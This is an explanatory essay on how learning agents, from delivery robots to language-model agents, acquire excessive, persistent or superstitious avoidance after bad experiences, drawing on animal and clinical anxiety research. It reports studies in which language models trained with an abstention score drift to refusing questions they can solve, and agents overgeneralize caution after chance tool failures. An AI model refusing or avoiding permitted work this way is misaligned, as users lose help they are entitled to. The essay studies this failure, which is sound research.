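# Pathologies of learned avoidance in agents that acquire safety from bad experiences

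## What learned avoidance is and how it can go wrong

Learned avoidance is behaviour that keeps an agent away from a bad outcome it has learned to expect. Psychologists have long studied it, mostly in rats, dogs and people. For example, a dog may learn that a shock follows a light and jump a barrier when the light comes on. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) calls this active avoidance because the dog has to do something. In passive avoidance, the animal holds back, as when a rat stays out of a dark compartment where it once got a shock. Both differ from escape, which means getting away from something bad that has already begun.

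Most avoidance is useful, and people who build artificial agents that learn from their own accidents want them to show some. But an agent that stays away from a place stops finding out what the place is like, so a wrong lesson can last for as long as the agent acts on it. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* (Ball and Gunaydin, 2022) describes this as a major reason anxiety disorders last: avoiding a feared situation brings immediate relief but keeps the patient from learning that the situation is safe. The question is whether artificial agents that acquire safety from bad experiences have such faults too.

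### Two kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents that learn by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state* (where it stands, what its sensors read), picks an *action*, and receives a *reward*, which is just a number and may be negative. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over the long run. For this it keeps *value estimates*, its current predictions of the total future reward from a state or an action. When the outcome differs from the prediction, the difference is the *prediction error*, and the agent moves its estimate part of the way towards what happened. In the simplest case, where an action leads straight to its outcome:

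new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward received − old estimate)

The learning rate sets how much one surprise changes the estimate. *Modeling Trait Anxiety* (Raymond, Steele and Seriès, 2017) describes a second setting, the "temperature", which controls how random the agent's choices are. At a high temperature the agent keeps trying actions that it rates poorly, while at a low one it nearly always repeats whatever has worked best.

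A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads text and decides what to do next, such as which software tool to call. The agent can learn without changing the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training, by writing notes about past runs and reading them before later ones. These notes are its *lesson memory*. A note such as "The export tool failed, use the other one" has roughly the same effect as a lowered value estimate in a reinforcement learner, but is stored as a sentence instead of a number.

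Such an agent may not learn to avoid anything at all. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models and found that all of them became more likely to write a tool call again after the failed call and its error message appeared in the transcript. When the models wrote their most likely output, they reproduced the failed call exactly on 19% of items, compared with 0% before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call's text in the transcript, regardless of the message that followed it.

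### The corridor and the detour

A delivery robot carries parcels from a storeroom to a loading bay. It can take a short corridor, which earns +10 when the trip is clear and −40 when the robot slips, or a detour, which always earns +6. A pipe sometimes leaks onto the corridor floor. The leak is the *hazard*, the thing that causes the bad outcome whether or not the agent knows about it.

Write p for the chance of slipping on any one trip. The average worth of the corridor is then

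10(1 − p) − 40p = 10 − 50p

and this equals the detour's 6 when p = 0.08. Below 8% the corridor is the better choice, and above 8% the detour is. So nobody can diagnose a fault just by watching the robot go the long way round. If it slips on 15% of trips, the corridor is worth 2.5 and a robot that avoids it is doing its job. If it slips on 2%, the corridor is worth 9 and the same behaviour throws away 3 points on every delivery.

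Avoiding too little is also a mistake when the slip rate is above the threshold. A robot that keeps using the corridor at a slip rate of 15% loses 3.5 points a trip. *Anhedonia influences threat avoidance and relief*, a study of avoidance in people, likewise treats too little avoidance as maladaptive because it means needless encounters with a real threat.

Clinicians rarely have a number like 8%. *Excessive generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior*, a review on chronic pain, calls the point at which useful caution turns harmful "often elusive", and Raymond and colleagues note that no objective rule determines when anxiety is appropriate. The robot's rewards are specified, so that point can be calculated exactly once the slip rate is known.

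Even when the right threshold for avoidance is known, training may not bring the learner to it. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a scoring rule of the same form for language models: +1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Under this rule, a rational agent answers only when its chance of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ). The corridor fits the same rule. Compared with the detour, a clear trip gains 4 and a slip loses 46, so λ is 46/4 = 11.5, and the robot should enter only when the chance of a clear trip exceeds 92%, which is equivalent to the earlier threshold of an 8% chance of a slip. Yet Che and colleagues proved that a model trained step by step on such scores can, under certain conditions, drift towards refusing everything. In their experiments, models stopped answering questions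 within ten training steps, though they could demonstrably still solve them.

A much simpler learner can also get stuck. Suppose the true slip rate is 2%, the robot's estimate for the corridor has settled at the correct value of 9, and its learning rate is 0.1. If the robot then slips, the prediction error is −40 − 9 = −49, and the estimate drops by 4.9 to 4.1. That is below the detour's 6, so a robot that always picks the higher estimate now takes the detour. Because it no longer enters the corridor, it gets no new prediction errors there, and the estimate stays at 4.1. Four clear trips in a row would raise the estimate back above 6, but the robot won't enter the corridor again unless its choices are partly random or somebody sends it in.

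*Re-exposure* is meeting the avoided situation again, so that the agent can learn whether it is still dangerous. *Extinction* is the weakening of a learned response when the outcome that taught it no longer occurs. In the corridor, extinction depends on re-exposure, which the avoidance prevents.

### Three suspected faults

**Overgeneralization** is avoidance that spreads to safe situations because they resemble the harmful one. The robot slips on the grey tiles of one corridor and afterwards avoids every corridor with grey tiles, including the dry ones. Some spread is useful, because without it the robot would have to fall once in each dangerous corridor to learn to avoid it. The spread becomes a fault when the similar corridors are actually below the 8% line.

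The "virtual farmer" task that Ball and Gunaydin describe, a laboratory game for people, closely resembles this example. Participants first learn that a certain shape goes with an electric shock. They then move a farmer to his crops by a short path, which brings a shock when that shape is on the screen, or by a long path, which is always safe but carries a penalty in the game. The experimenters also show shapes that resemble the dangerous one but have never come with a shock. They measure overgeneralization by how often people take the long path when they see those shapes.

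*Anxiety sensitivity and intolerance of uncertainty track distinct neurobehavioral dimensions of avoidance* reports that people with anxiety-related disorders generalize avoidance more than healthy controls do. Their avoidance fell off less steeply as cues grew less like the real threat, but they also avoided the real threat cue less than controls did. A test of total avoidance could miss these differences because they have opposite effects on the total.

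**Persistence** is avoidance that outlasts the hazard. Suppose the pipe leaks badly, the robot slips on one trip in five, and the corridor is worth 0. The robot rightly learns to take the detour. Then a plumber fixes the pipe, the slip rate falls to 1%, and the corridor is worth 9.5. If the robot still takes the detour a thousand deliveries later, it is acting on a lesson that is no longer true. The classic animal case, which Krypotos and colleagues retell, comes from Solomon and his co-workers. They trained dogs to jump a barrier when they heard a buzzer that had come with shocks, then switched the shock device off for good and kept sounding the buzzer. The dogs went on jumping long afterwards. Theories of avoidance try to explain why some learners persist like this and others gradually stop.

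**Superstitious safety behaviour** is a precaution that prevents nothing but that the agent keeps taking because nothing bad followed it. After its fall, the robot happens to sound its horn before it next enters the corridor, and the trip goes well. At a slip rate of 2%, the following trip will probably go well too, with or without the horn. If the robot credits the horn, it will keep sounding it indefinitely and never make a trip without it for comparison. *Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder* describes the same mistake in socially anxious people. They avoid eye contact or rehearse their sentences, and when the conversation goes fine, they credit the precaution rather than other people liking them well enough.

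Wong and Pittig (2021), in *A dimensional measure of safety behavior*, call safety behaviour adaptive when it effectively prevents harm, and maladaptive when it is out of proportion to the threat or continues without one. Driving slowly over the wet patch would therefore be adaptive if it reduced slipping. Slowing down and honking look equally prudent to an observer, and only a trip without the precaution can show whether it prevents harm.

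### Wrong about the world, or unreasonable on the evidence

Under the 8% rule, we judge avoidance by the true slip rate, which the robot doesn't know. To tell whether the *learner* is faulty, we have to ask instead whether the detour was a sensible choice given what the robot had seen.

Suppose a robot starts by treating every slip rate in the corridor from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising probabilities in the light of evidence. If it slips once in ten trips, its estimate of the slip rate is 2/12, or about 17%, and it should take the detour on the next trip. If the true rate is 2%, that estimate is wrong, but the robot has done nothing unreasonable. This kind of bad luck isn't rare, since at a 2% rate about one robot in six would slip exactly once in ten trips. After one slip in a hundred trips, however, the estimate would be 2/102, just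 under 2%, and a robot that then abandoned the corridor would be ignoring most of its evidence. The learner in the earlier example does this because its learning rate is fixed at 0.1, so one slip moves its estimate by the same amount after a hundred trips as after ten.

The second standard is harder to apply than it looks, for two reasons. First, a choice that is sensible for the next trip can be a poor policy for the year. A robot with thousands of deliveries ahead may benefit from trying a corridor that currently looks bad a few more times to learn more about it. Second, conditions can change. If the pipe might have burst this morning, the latest slip should count for more than the ninety-nine clear trips before it.

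The second complication arose with language-model agents in *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026). After the more reliable of two tools failed by chance, agents that read a lesson written from that failure chose the less reliable tool in 11.6% of next runs, compared with 0.4% when they read an irrelevant note instead. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the record left open whether failures were independent of each other, and about 4 when it stated that they were. Nakayashiki counts the choice as a clear error only when the record stated that failures were independent, which seems right, since otherwise a recent failure may be a sign that the tool has broken.

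Even a reasonable learner will often be too pessimistic. Denrell and March (2001) named the mechanism the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Learners try options with bad early results less often, so they have less chance to correct errors about them. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), a learner draws two payoffs from an option whose true average is zero, then ten more if those two look good but only one more if they look bad. If it simply averages the payoffs, its estimate is negative about 59% of the time. The paper also shows that Bayesian learners who sample an option more when it looks better are correct on average. With normally distributed payoffs and prior, however, more than half of them underestimate the option, and a minority with high estimates offsets them. So if most robots in a fleet underrate their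 corridors, that doesn't prove that any of them reasons badly.

The same distinction matters in the clinic. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues argue in *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (2018) that Bayesian models can separate odd-looking beliefs that are close to normal, given a patient's concerns, from those that aren't. With artificial agents, the comparison can be exact. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small language models learned from nine million puzzle games played by an ideal Bayesian player, so the correct readiness to switch was known for every run of failures. Before any reinforcement learning, the models switched about as often as the ideal player did.

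The repair depends on which standard the robot fails. A robot that is wrong but reasonable needs more experience of the corridor, but an unreasonable one will misread that experience too unless we change how it learns.

### What would count as inheriting a fault

Here, "pathology" describes behaviour and implies neither suffering nor a clinical diagnosis. Schulz and Dayan (2020), in *Computational Psychiatry for Computers*, likewise study bad decisions and explicitly set emotions aside, because there is little agreement about emotions even in animals. They argue that we should expect human-like faults in machines because many such faults come from the decision problem itself. Any agent can get stuck if it must act in a changing world it only partly knows and its own choices determine what it gets to see. This argument rests on the structure of the problem that humans and machines share, and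 it doesn't show how often real agents get stuck.

Resemblance alone is also not enough to settle the matter. Researchers who use animals to study human mental disorders have faced this problem for decades. *Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) describes three criteria that the psychologist Paul Willner proposed for judging such models. Face validity means that the animal shows similar symptoms. Construct validity means that similar processes and causes produce those symptoms. Predictive validity means that treatments work in the animal if they work in people, and fail if they don't. Applied to artificial agents, these criteria require the same behaviour, the same cause and a response to the same remedy.

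An animal model of a disorder can meet some criteria better than others. In the learned helplessness experiments, dogs that had received inescapable shocks later accepted shocks passively even when they could escape. Various antidepressants reverse this helplessness, which supports its use as a model of depression. The symptoms support that use less well, because people with other disorders show the same helplessness.

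The cause to look for in avoidance is the loop described above, in which the agent stays away, so it learns nothing, so it stays away. A robot may also avoid a safe corridor for reasons that don't involve this loop, such as a map that marks the corridor as closed or an owner who set the penalty for an accident too high. If the penalty for a slip should be 4 points instead of 40, the corridor is the better route up to a slip rate of about 29%. A robot that avoids it at 15% is then correctly solving what Schulz and Dayan call the "wrong problem".

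The remedy to try is *response prevention*, which means blocking or penalising the avoidance response so that the agent meets the feared situation. Therapists combine it with exposure, and Krypotos and colleagues judge the combination more effective against avoidance than exposure alone. The robot whose estimate was stuck at 4.1 should respond to it after four clear trips. The robot with the bad map could make a hundred clear trips and still go back to the detour. A language-model agent is harder to predict, because the old warning may stay in its lesson memory for the next run even if all the forced trips go well.

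## Predicting from the learning mechanism whether avoidance will persist

When a dog jumps the barrier in time, no shock comes. It jumps again on the next trial, and before long it jumps sooner. Animals usually repeat an action because of something that followed it, such as food, but nothing follows the dog's jump. Lloyd and Dayan (2016), in *Safety out of control*, call this perhaps the most venerable puzzle about learning from bad outcomes: how can the absence of an event influence behaviour?

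What rewards avoidance also affects how long it should last. Once the hazard is gone, a dog that learned to avoid shocks by jumping gets no shock whether it jumps or not. If the absence of a shock is enough to reward jumping, the dog could keep jumping for the rest of its life. If the reward is relief from fear, it shrinks as the fear fades, and the jumping should stop. The same reasoning is easier to apply to an artificial agent because its builder can read the learning rule.

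### Relief from fear

Early psychologists treated learned avoidance as a reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs at the sound of a metronome that had been paired with food. Krypotos and colleagues explain that the comparison failed because a dog in an avoidance experiment can prevent a shock by jumping, whereas Pavlov's dogs got food whether or not they salivated. Behaviourists also couldn't accept that the dog jumps because jumping prevents the shock, since the cause of the jump would then be an event that hasn't happened.

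Orval Mowrer's *two-factor theory*, from 1947, explains avoidance by something that does happen, a drop in fear. A dog first learns to fear a signal because shocks follow it. Jumping then ends the signal or takes the dog away from it, and the drop in fear rewards the jump. In Mowrer's view, the dog was escaping from the signal, and the missing shock was a by-product.

If relief from fear drives the jumping, the jumping should fade after the experimenter switches off the shocks. The signal keeps arriving without a shock, so the dog should become less afraid and get less relief from jumping. If the shocks are still on, a dog that stops jumping soon gets another one and becomes afraid again. A dog that jumps for relief would therefore test the hazard from time to time.

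### Dogs without fear and rats without a warning

The dogs that Solomon, Kamin and Wynne trained to jump a barrier in the early 1950s didn't behave this way. They kept jumping even when the experimenters repeatedly presented the signal without shock, which normally reduces fear. Krypotos and colleagues count this among the first evidence that avoidance can continue without fear. Yet the fear came back when the experimenters prevented the dogs from jumping.

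Solomon and Wynne proposed that quick jumping conserves anxiety. A dog that jumps at once ends the signal before much fear builds up, so it never gets the long, harmless exposure to the signal that would extinguish its fear. This explains why blocked dogs became afraid again. It explains less clearly what keeps rewarding the quick jumps, because a dog that feels little fear can't get much relief from jumping.

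Another result fits Mowrer's two-factor theory better. Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, reports that punishing an avoidance response with the same shock that taught it generally strengthens it at first. In an experiment he describes, Carlsmith trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, then punished their running. Rats stopped running sooner when the punishment differed from the original threat. The theory would predict this if a familiar shock renews the old fear and fear drives the running. Penalising a robot's needless caution could similarly strengthen it if the robot associates the penalty with the place instead of with its own retreat.

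Avoidance without a warning signal poses a separate difficulty for Mowrer's theory. In Sidman's experiments, shocks came at fixed intervals with no tone or light beforehand, and rats still learned to avoid them. Defenders of Mowrer replied that the passage of time can itself become a frightening signal, and Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* repeats this reply. For example, a rat could learn to expect a shock after twenty seconds without one.

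In 1966 Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline made that reply much harder to defend. They shocked rats at irregular intervals, so the time since the last shock was little help in predicting the next. Pressing a lever made the shocks less frequent but didn't stop them. The rats learned to press it, and Herrnstein and Hineline concluded that a reduction in shocks is itself rewarding.

This conclusion poses no philosophical problem for a reinforcement learner, which estimates future harm and values an action more highly if it lowers that estimate. But it is hard to tell when an irregular hazard has gone. If a robot used to slip on 2% of its trips through a corridor, it needs about 149 trips without a slip before a run that long would have had less than a 5% chance at the old rate. Avoidance can therefore persist for a long time even in an agent that willingly re-exposes itself to the situation.

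### Expecting harm that never gets tested

In Seligman and Johnston's 1973 theory, avoidance can continue without fear. The animal prefers no shock to a shock, and it expects that jumping leads to no shock and that staying put leads to a shock. After the experimenter turns the shocks off, every jump confirms the first expectation. The second is now false, but the animal never discovers this because it never stays put. A language-model agent could store the two expectations as sentences in its lesson memory.

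Seligman and Johnston kept Mowrer's conditioned fear as a separate, emotional part of their theory and didn't say how it relates to the expectations. As Krypotos and colleagues point out, this leaves unexplained why the dogs' fear returned when the jump was blocked. Peter Lovibond's *expectancy model* explains this by making fear depend on the expected outcome. A dog that is about to jump expects no shock and is calm, but if someone blocks the jump, it expects a shock and becomes afraid. Because Lovibond treats the expectations as explicit knowledge, animals and people could also get them by watching others, and people could get them by being told.

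*Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* (Radell, Beck and colleagues, 2015) summarises a study by Lovibond's group of people who had learned to press a button to avoid a shock. After the shocks ended, people who were prevented from pressing lost their fear faster than those who could still press, as measured by skin sweating and how strongly they expected a shock. Those who could still press could attribute the missing shock to the button. Psychologists call this effect *protection from extinction*.

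Bayes' rule shows how complete the protection can be. Suppose a delivery robot waits in a loading bay between jobs. When a lamp lights, a broken pipe floods the bay half the time, and a flood costs the robot 20 points. It can stay or drive up a ramp to dry ground. A plumber has since fixed the pipe, but the robot still thinks there is a 90% chance that it's broken. If it stays and remains dry, its belief that the pipe is fixed rises from 10% to

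0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%

and after ten dry stays the belief exceeds 99%. On the ramp, the robot would be dry with a working pipe and equally dry with a broken one. The 0.5 becomes 1, and the belief stays at exactly 10% after one trip up the ramp or after ten thousand.

The calculation also shows that the robot could stop avoiding the bay without first entering it. If the robot has a camera and can see from the ramp that the floor is dry, that is evidence that the bay is safe. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient, "Susie", who avoided coffee shops because she believed that everyone who went in was very well dressed and that people would mock her. She stood out of sight near one for an hour and recorded what the customers wore. Most dressed casually, and by her own account this alone gave her the courage to start going in. One patient's story is only an illustration, but it fits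 a learner that reasons from a model of the world, which can revise its forecast for a place it hasn't entered.

Avoidance can also last because something pleasant comes with it. A *safety signal* is a cue that regularly accompanies the absence of harm. In an experiment by Rescorla and LoLordo, dogs jumped when they heard a tone that had come with shock and held back when they heard one that had come without it. Animals also learn avoidance faster when the response takes them to a safe place, which suggests that safety cues can act as rewards.

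Radell and colleagues modelled rats that had 240 training trials. In each trial, a tone sounded for 60 seconds before the shocks began, and pressing a lever ended the trial. For half of the rats, a flashing light then marked the safe interval. When the experimenters removed both the shock and the light, females trained with the light stopped pressing sooner than females trained without it, while the two groups of males did not differ. The simulations worked best when they treated the light as a reward for pressing. A builder can create the same arrangement by giving an agent a small reward for each precaution, which the agent continues to receive after the hazard has gone.

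### The actor keeps what the critic forgets

An *actor-critic* model has a critic that predicts how good states are and an actor that uses the critic's prediction errors to adjust its choices. Myers, Smith and colleagues (2014) note in *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* that such models share features with both two-factor and expectancy theories. They list several, including Maia's, that reproduce results from barrier-jumping experiments. The basic actor-critic gives a simple explanation of why a calm animal keeps avoiding.

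Return to the loading bay before the repair. The ramp has been out of order, so the robot has had to stay, and its value estimate for the lit lamp has settled at −10 (half of the 20-point loss). The ramp reopens and leads to a state worth 0. Let the actor's preferences for driving up and for staying both start at 0, and set both learning rates to 0.1. After each choice, the learner calculates

prediction error = reward + value of next state − value of current state

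new value of current state = old value + 0.1 × prediction error

new preference for the chosen action = old preference + 0.1 × prediction error

On the first trip up the ramp, the reward is 0 and the error is 0 + 0 − (−10) = +10. The robot's prospects have improved by 10 points, and the learner treats this improvement like a reward. This is how the actor-critic explains why avoidance can be reinforced when no shock occurs. If the robot takes the ramp every time the lamp lights, the numbers change as follows.

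| Trip up the ramp | Prediction error | Value of lit lamp afterwards | Preference for ramp afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −9 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | −8.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.9 | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| 50 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.95 |

Each error is nine tenths of the one before, so the errors add up to 100, and the preference rises by 0.1 × 100 = 10. The lamp gradually loses its bad value, which corresponds to the dog's fading fear. The preference remains because an error of 0 doesn't change it. Relief is needed here only to build the response, whereas in Mowrer's theory it must continue in order to maintain the response.

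None of these numbers depends on whether the pipe still leaks, because a robot on the ramp gets the same rewards either way and this learner has no other information.

Once the critic has learned to expect the effort of avoiding, that effort doesn't weaken the habit. Suppose each trip up the ramp loses the agent 0.2 points. The first error is then 9.8 instead of 10, the errors again shrink towards 0, and the preference rises by 9.8. The lamp's value settles at −0.2, which already includes the penalty, so later trips produce no error and don't lower the preference. If the penalty later increased, the preference would fall, but only until the critic had learned to predict the new amount.

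To reverse the preference, the robot has to stay in the bay. If it stays once after the repair, the error is 0 − (−0.2) = +0.2, so the preference for staying rises by 0.02 and the lamp's value improves to −0.18. The preference for the ramp can fall only after this. On the next trip up the ramp, the error is −0.2 − (−0.18) = −0.02, and that preference falls by 0.002.

Left to itself, the robot will hardly ever find out. Under a common choice rule with the temperature set to 1, a preference of 9.8 for the ramp against 0 for staying means that it stays about once in 18,000 trials. Blocking the ramp and then reopening it narrows the gap only to 9.4. A long run of forced, dry stays adds 0.2 in total to the preference for staying, and when the ramp reopens, the preference for the ramp drops by 0.2 before the critic again expects the cost. The corridor robot, which stored a separate value for each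 action, needed only four clear trips.

These results depend on details of the update rule. Many current actor-critic programs shrink the actor's step as an action becomes nearly certain, so the preference would rise by less than 10, although a positive error would still never lower it. Myers and colleagues changed something more important. Their actor moves its preference towards the latest prediction error instead of adding the error on:

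new preference = old preference + learning rate × (prediction error − old preference)

With no penalty for using the ramp and the same learning rates as before, the preference peaks at about 3.9 around the tenth trip and falls to about 0.3 by the fiftieth. It fades even though the robot never stays in the bay, because a prediction error near 0 reduces it. This robot would soon test the bay again whether or not the pipe still leaked. An algorithm's name is therefore a poor guide to whether avoidance will persist, since both learners are actor-critics but this one loses its avoidance within fifty trips while the other keeps it almost indefinitely.

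### What rats do when the shocks stop

Moutoussis and colleagues reproduce a rodent experiment in which the animals at first couldn't avoid a shock that came about ten seconds after a light turned on. The experimenters then opened the way to safety and switched off the shocks at the same moment, so no jump ever prevented a shock. The animals still jumped sooner and sooner over the first 20 trials and kept jumping for many more. After 270 trials, they were staying in the old shock compartment beyond the time when the shock used to come.

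The animals' increasing speed fits the actor-critic well, since its prediction errors are largest at the start. Two-factor theory can also account for it, because the animals still had plenty of fear to escape from. Expectancy theory is consistent with the animals jumping but doesn't explain why they speed up.

The plain actor-critic, which stayed only once in 18,000 trials, has trouble explaining the later decline in avoidance. Moutoussis and colleagues reproduce it by dividing the wait between light and shock into a series of states and giving each jump a small penalty. An animal that jumps at once never meets the later states, so these keep their bad values. Occasionally it jumps a little late, reaches one of them and gets no shock. That state becomes slightly less bad, the animal lingers there more often, and it jumps later and later until it stops avoiding. Blocking the jump also worked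 as a treatment in their simulation. It only had to improve the bad values enough to "unstick" decision making, and the simulated animal then learned the rest by itself. The plain rule above predicts a much worse outcome for the same treatment.

Not all rats take hundreds of trials. In *Altered activity of the medial prefrontal cortex and amygdala during acquisition*, rats with ten sessions of lever-press training began avoiding less within six shock-free sessions. Passive avoidance can last much longer in calendar time. *Handling and novel object recognition modulate fear response and endocannabinoid signaling* followed ten rats that had received one mild shock in a dark compartment. 80% of them stayed out of it a day later and again after two months, but only 44% did after six months and 33% after seven. The rats may have forgotten, or some may have crossed during an earlier test and found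 the compartment safe. An artificial agent whose stored values don't decay can lose its avoidance only in the second way, so the passage of time alone won't change it.

Wistar-Kyoto rats, an inbred strain used to study vulnerability to anxiety, learn avoidance faster than ordinary Sprague-Dawley rats and give it up more slowly. They also don't show the "warm-up" seen in ordinary rats, which avoid less at the start of a session than at the end of the previous one and so get a few chances to discover that the shocks have stopped. Myers and colleagues could turn one simulated strain into the other by changing three settings in their model, which control exploration, repetition of past actions and the critic's learning rate. A good fit is weak evidence when that many settings can be adjusted, but the model also predicted that the strains would still differ if sessions were 24 hours apart instead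 of 48, and an experiment with live rats confirmed this.

A shortage of evidence doesn't fully explain why the Wistar-Kyoto rats kept avoiding. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* describes animals that were avoiding less by the end of a shock-free session but avoided again on the first trial of the next. They had apparently learned from the safe session, but what they learned didn't carry over. An evaluator who sees an agent improve within one run should therefore also check the first trial of the next run.

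The plain actor-critic also has difficulty explaining the effect of longer training on fear. *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* compared rats trained for 8 days with rats trained for 20. A transparent barrier then kept both groups off the safe platform for four days while tones sounded without shocks. The 20-day rats lost their fear more slowly and avoided more persistently afterwards. The actor-critic predicts that they would lose their fear faster, because the more often the robot takes the ramp, the closer the lamp's value gets to 0 and the less there is to extinguish.

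Avoidance does not always protect fear from extinction. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports three experiments that compared avoiding rats with "yoked" partners, which received the same shocks but couldn't control them. Both groups lost their fear of the tone to a similar degree, even in the two experiments where the platform was available during extinction. If the avoiders had attributed the missing shock entirely to standing on the platform, they should have stayed afraid for longer. This result concerns only fear, and avoidance can persist after fear has gone. Ball and Gunaydin suggest that such avoidance may have become a habit with its own brain circuitry, a separation that resembles the division between actor and critic.

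In people, avoidance seems particularly persistent when it carries no penalty. *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans* used a button that people could press without penalty, and they kept pressing it despite a procedure that extinguishes fear. The ramp calculation leads to the same expectation. If using the ramp carried no penalty, a dry stay would produce an error of 0 once the critic had settled, and the robot would never have a reason to change. Such avoidance also doesn't reduce the robot's reward, so a builder who objects to it has to add a penalty to the reward.

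Moutoussis and colleagues identify a larger failure in their model. Its simulated animals eventually stop avoiding, but many patients don't. In some patients the fear even grows without any new harm, which avoidance alone can't cause. A Bayesian robot's fear can persist without new harm but can't grow, because a dry stay in the bay can only make the robot more confident in the pipe, and a trip up the ramp leaves its belief unchanged. Moutoussis and colleagues tentatively suggest that anxious people treat a harmless outcome as a near miss, as when Susie leaves a coffee shop thinking that someone almost mocked her. An artificial agent could acquire the same fault if its builder scored every uneventful trip near a suspected hazard as a close call.

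Lloyd and Dayan (2019), in *Pavlovian-instrumental interactions in active avoidance*, found that learning from consequences was enough to explain the behavior of rats that avoided shocks well. To explain the poor avoiders, they had to add inborn reactions that interfere with the learned response. A robot has no such reactions unless someone builds them in, so the learning rules may fit artificial agents better than they fit rats.

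The table gives each account's prediction for the robot in the loading bay after the plumber has fixed the pipe. The predictions assume that the lamp still lights and that using the ramp carries a small penalty.

| How the robot learns | If nobody intervenes | If someone blocks the ramp for many dry trials | If it only watches the dry bay from the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief from present fear (Mowrer) | Avoidance fades as the lamp loses its bad value | Avoidance fades sooner | No clear prediction |
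| Explicit expectations (Seligman and Johnston, Lovibond) | Avoidance continues, because the robot never tests what happens if it stays | Avoidance stops once the dry trials outweigh the old belief, unless the robot credits another precaution | Avoidance can stop |
| Plain actor-critic | Avoidance continues almost indefinitely | Avoidance barely weakens | No change |
| Actor-critic with a fading preference (Myers and colleagues) | Avoidance fades, and would do so even if the pipe still leaked | The preference for the ramp doesn't fade while the robot can't use it | No change |
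| State-by-state learner that sometimes responds late (Moutoussis and colleagues) | Avoidance drifts later and stops, possibly after hundreds of trials | Avoidance weakens enough for the robot to learn the rest by itself | No change |

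## Choosing how an agent learns from harm

A false alarm occurs when an agent learns to treat a safe action as dangerous. Even a reasonable learner will pick up some false alarms, so a builder needs to know which observations would correct them and whether the agent will still make those observations once it starts avoiding the action. For the delivery robot, the most direct evidence is a series of trips through the corridor without harm. Whether it makes those trips depends on how its builder designed it to learn from harm.

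### A penalty in the reward

The simplest method is to subtract points for harm, as with the corridor's −40. Some variants, such as intrinsic fear, also penalise states that seem close to a disaster. With this method, the robot will return to a corridor it has wrongly given up only through random choices.

With a neural network, the damage can spread well beyond one corridor. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained agents on a small island drawn as a grid. The agent was rewarded only for reaching a goal cell. Stepping into the water brought a penalty and ended the attempt. Each attempt used one of four versions of the island, chosen at random, with different shorelines, starts and goals, so that the agent couldn't memorise a route. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action, in this case from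 an image of the whole grid.

After early falls into the water, the network gave low values to every cell, including the inland ones. The agent soon stopped exploring. It had no action for standing still, so it stepped back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the attempt timed out after 100 steps. Those steps produced data only about familiar cells. They did not include the goal, whose reward would have raised the estimates.

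Mani and colleagues then gave another agent one extra input, the distance from its cell to the nearest water. This agent learned low values for cells beside the water and high values for cells three steps away. It kept exploring and found the best route. The first agent had failed to learn the difference between risky and safe cells from the penalty alone, which is probably hard to do from pictures that are identical except for the agent's position.

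Mani and colleagues attribute this kind of overcaution to *primacy bias*, the lasting influence of an agent's earliest experiences on what it learns later. Evgenii Nikishin and co-workers described the bias in 2022 and proposed resetting the agent so that it explores afresh. When Mani and colleagues tried this with a deep Q-network, failures during training rose significantly and performance barely improved. A reset erases what the agent has learned about real dangers as well as its false alarms, so it has to run into those dangers again to relearn them.

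### A limit on expected cost

Instead of choosing a penalty, a builder can record harm separately from reward and put a limit on it. The standard form is the *constrained Markov decision process*. At each step t the agent receives a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ, and it looks for the policy (a rule for choosing actions) that solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

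Here E is the average over many runs, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight, and d is the limit.

Suppose a slip now earns the robot nothing instead of −40, but the robot must keep its expected number of slips to at most 0.05 per trip. After some bad luck, it believes that it slips on 15% of corridor trips. The corridor's expected reward is still higher than the detour's, 8.5 against 6, so the best policy within the limit is to take the corridor on one trip in three (0.15 × 1/3 = 0.05). If the true slip rate is 2%, those trips will gradually correct the estimate, and as it falls the robot may use the corridor more often. A limit above zero therefore lets the agent keep testing a risk it has overestimated. With a limit of zero, even a tiny estimated slip rate rules out the corridor.

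*Lagrangian methods* enforce the limit through a price, λ. They maximise

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

and raise λ when the cost exceeds the limit or lower it when the cost is below. If λ stayed at 40, we would be back at the original corridor example with its 8% threshold. Suppose instead that λ starts at 40 and changes after each trip by 10 × (cost − 0.05). Every detour lowers it by 0.5. A robot that still believes in the 15% slip rate will prefer the corridor again once λ drops below 16.7, which takes 47 detours. It has learned nothing about the corridor in the meantime, but it goes back and finds out. With a limit of zero, detours leave λ unchanged and each slip raises it, so it never comes down.

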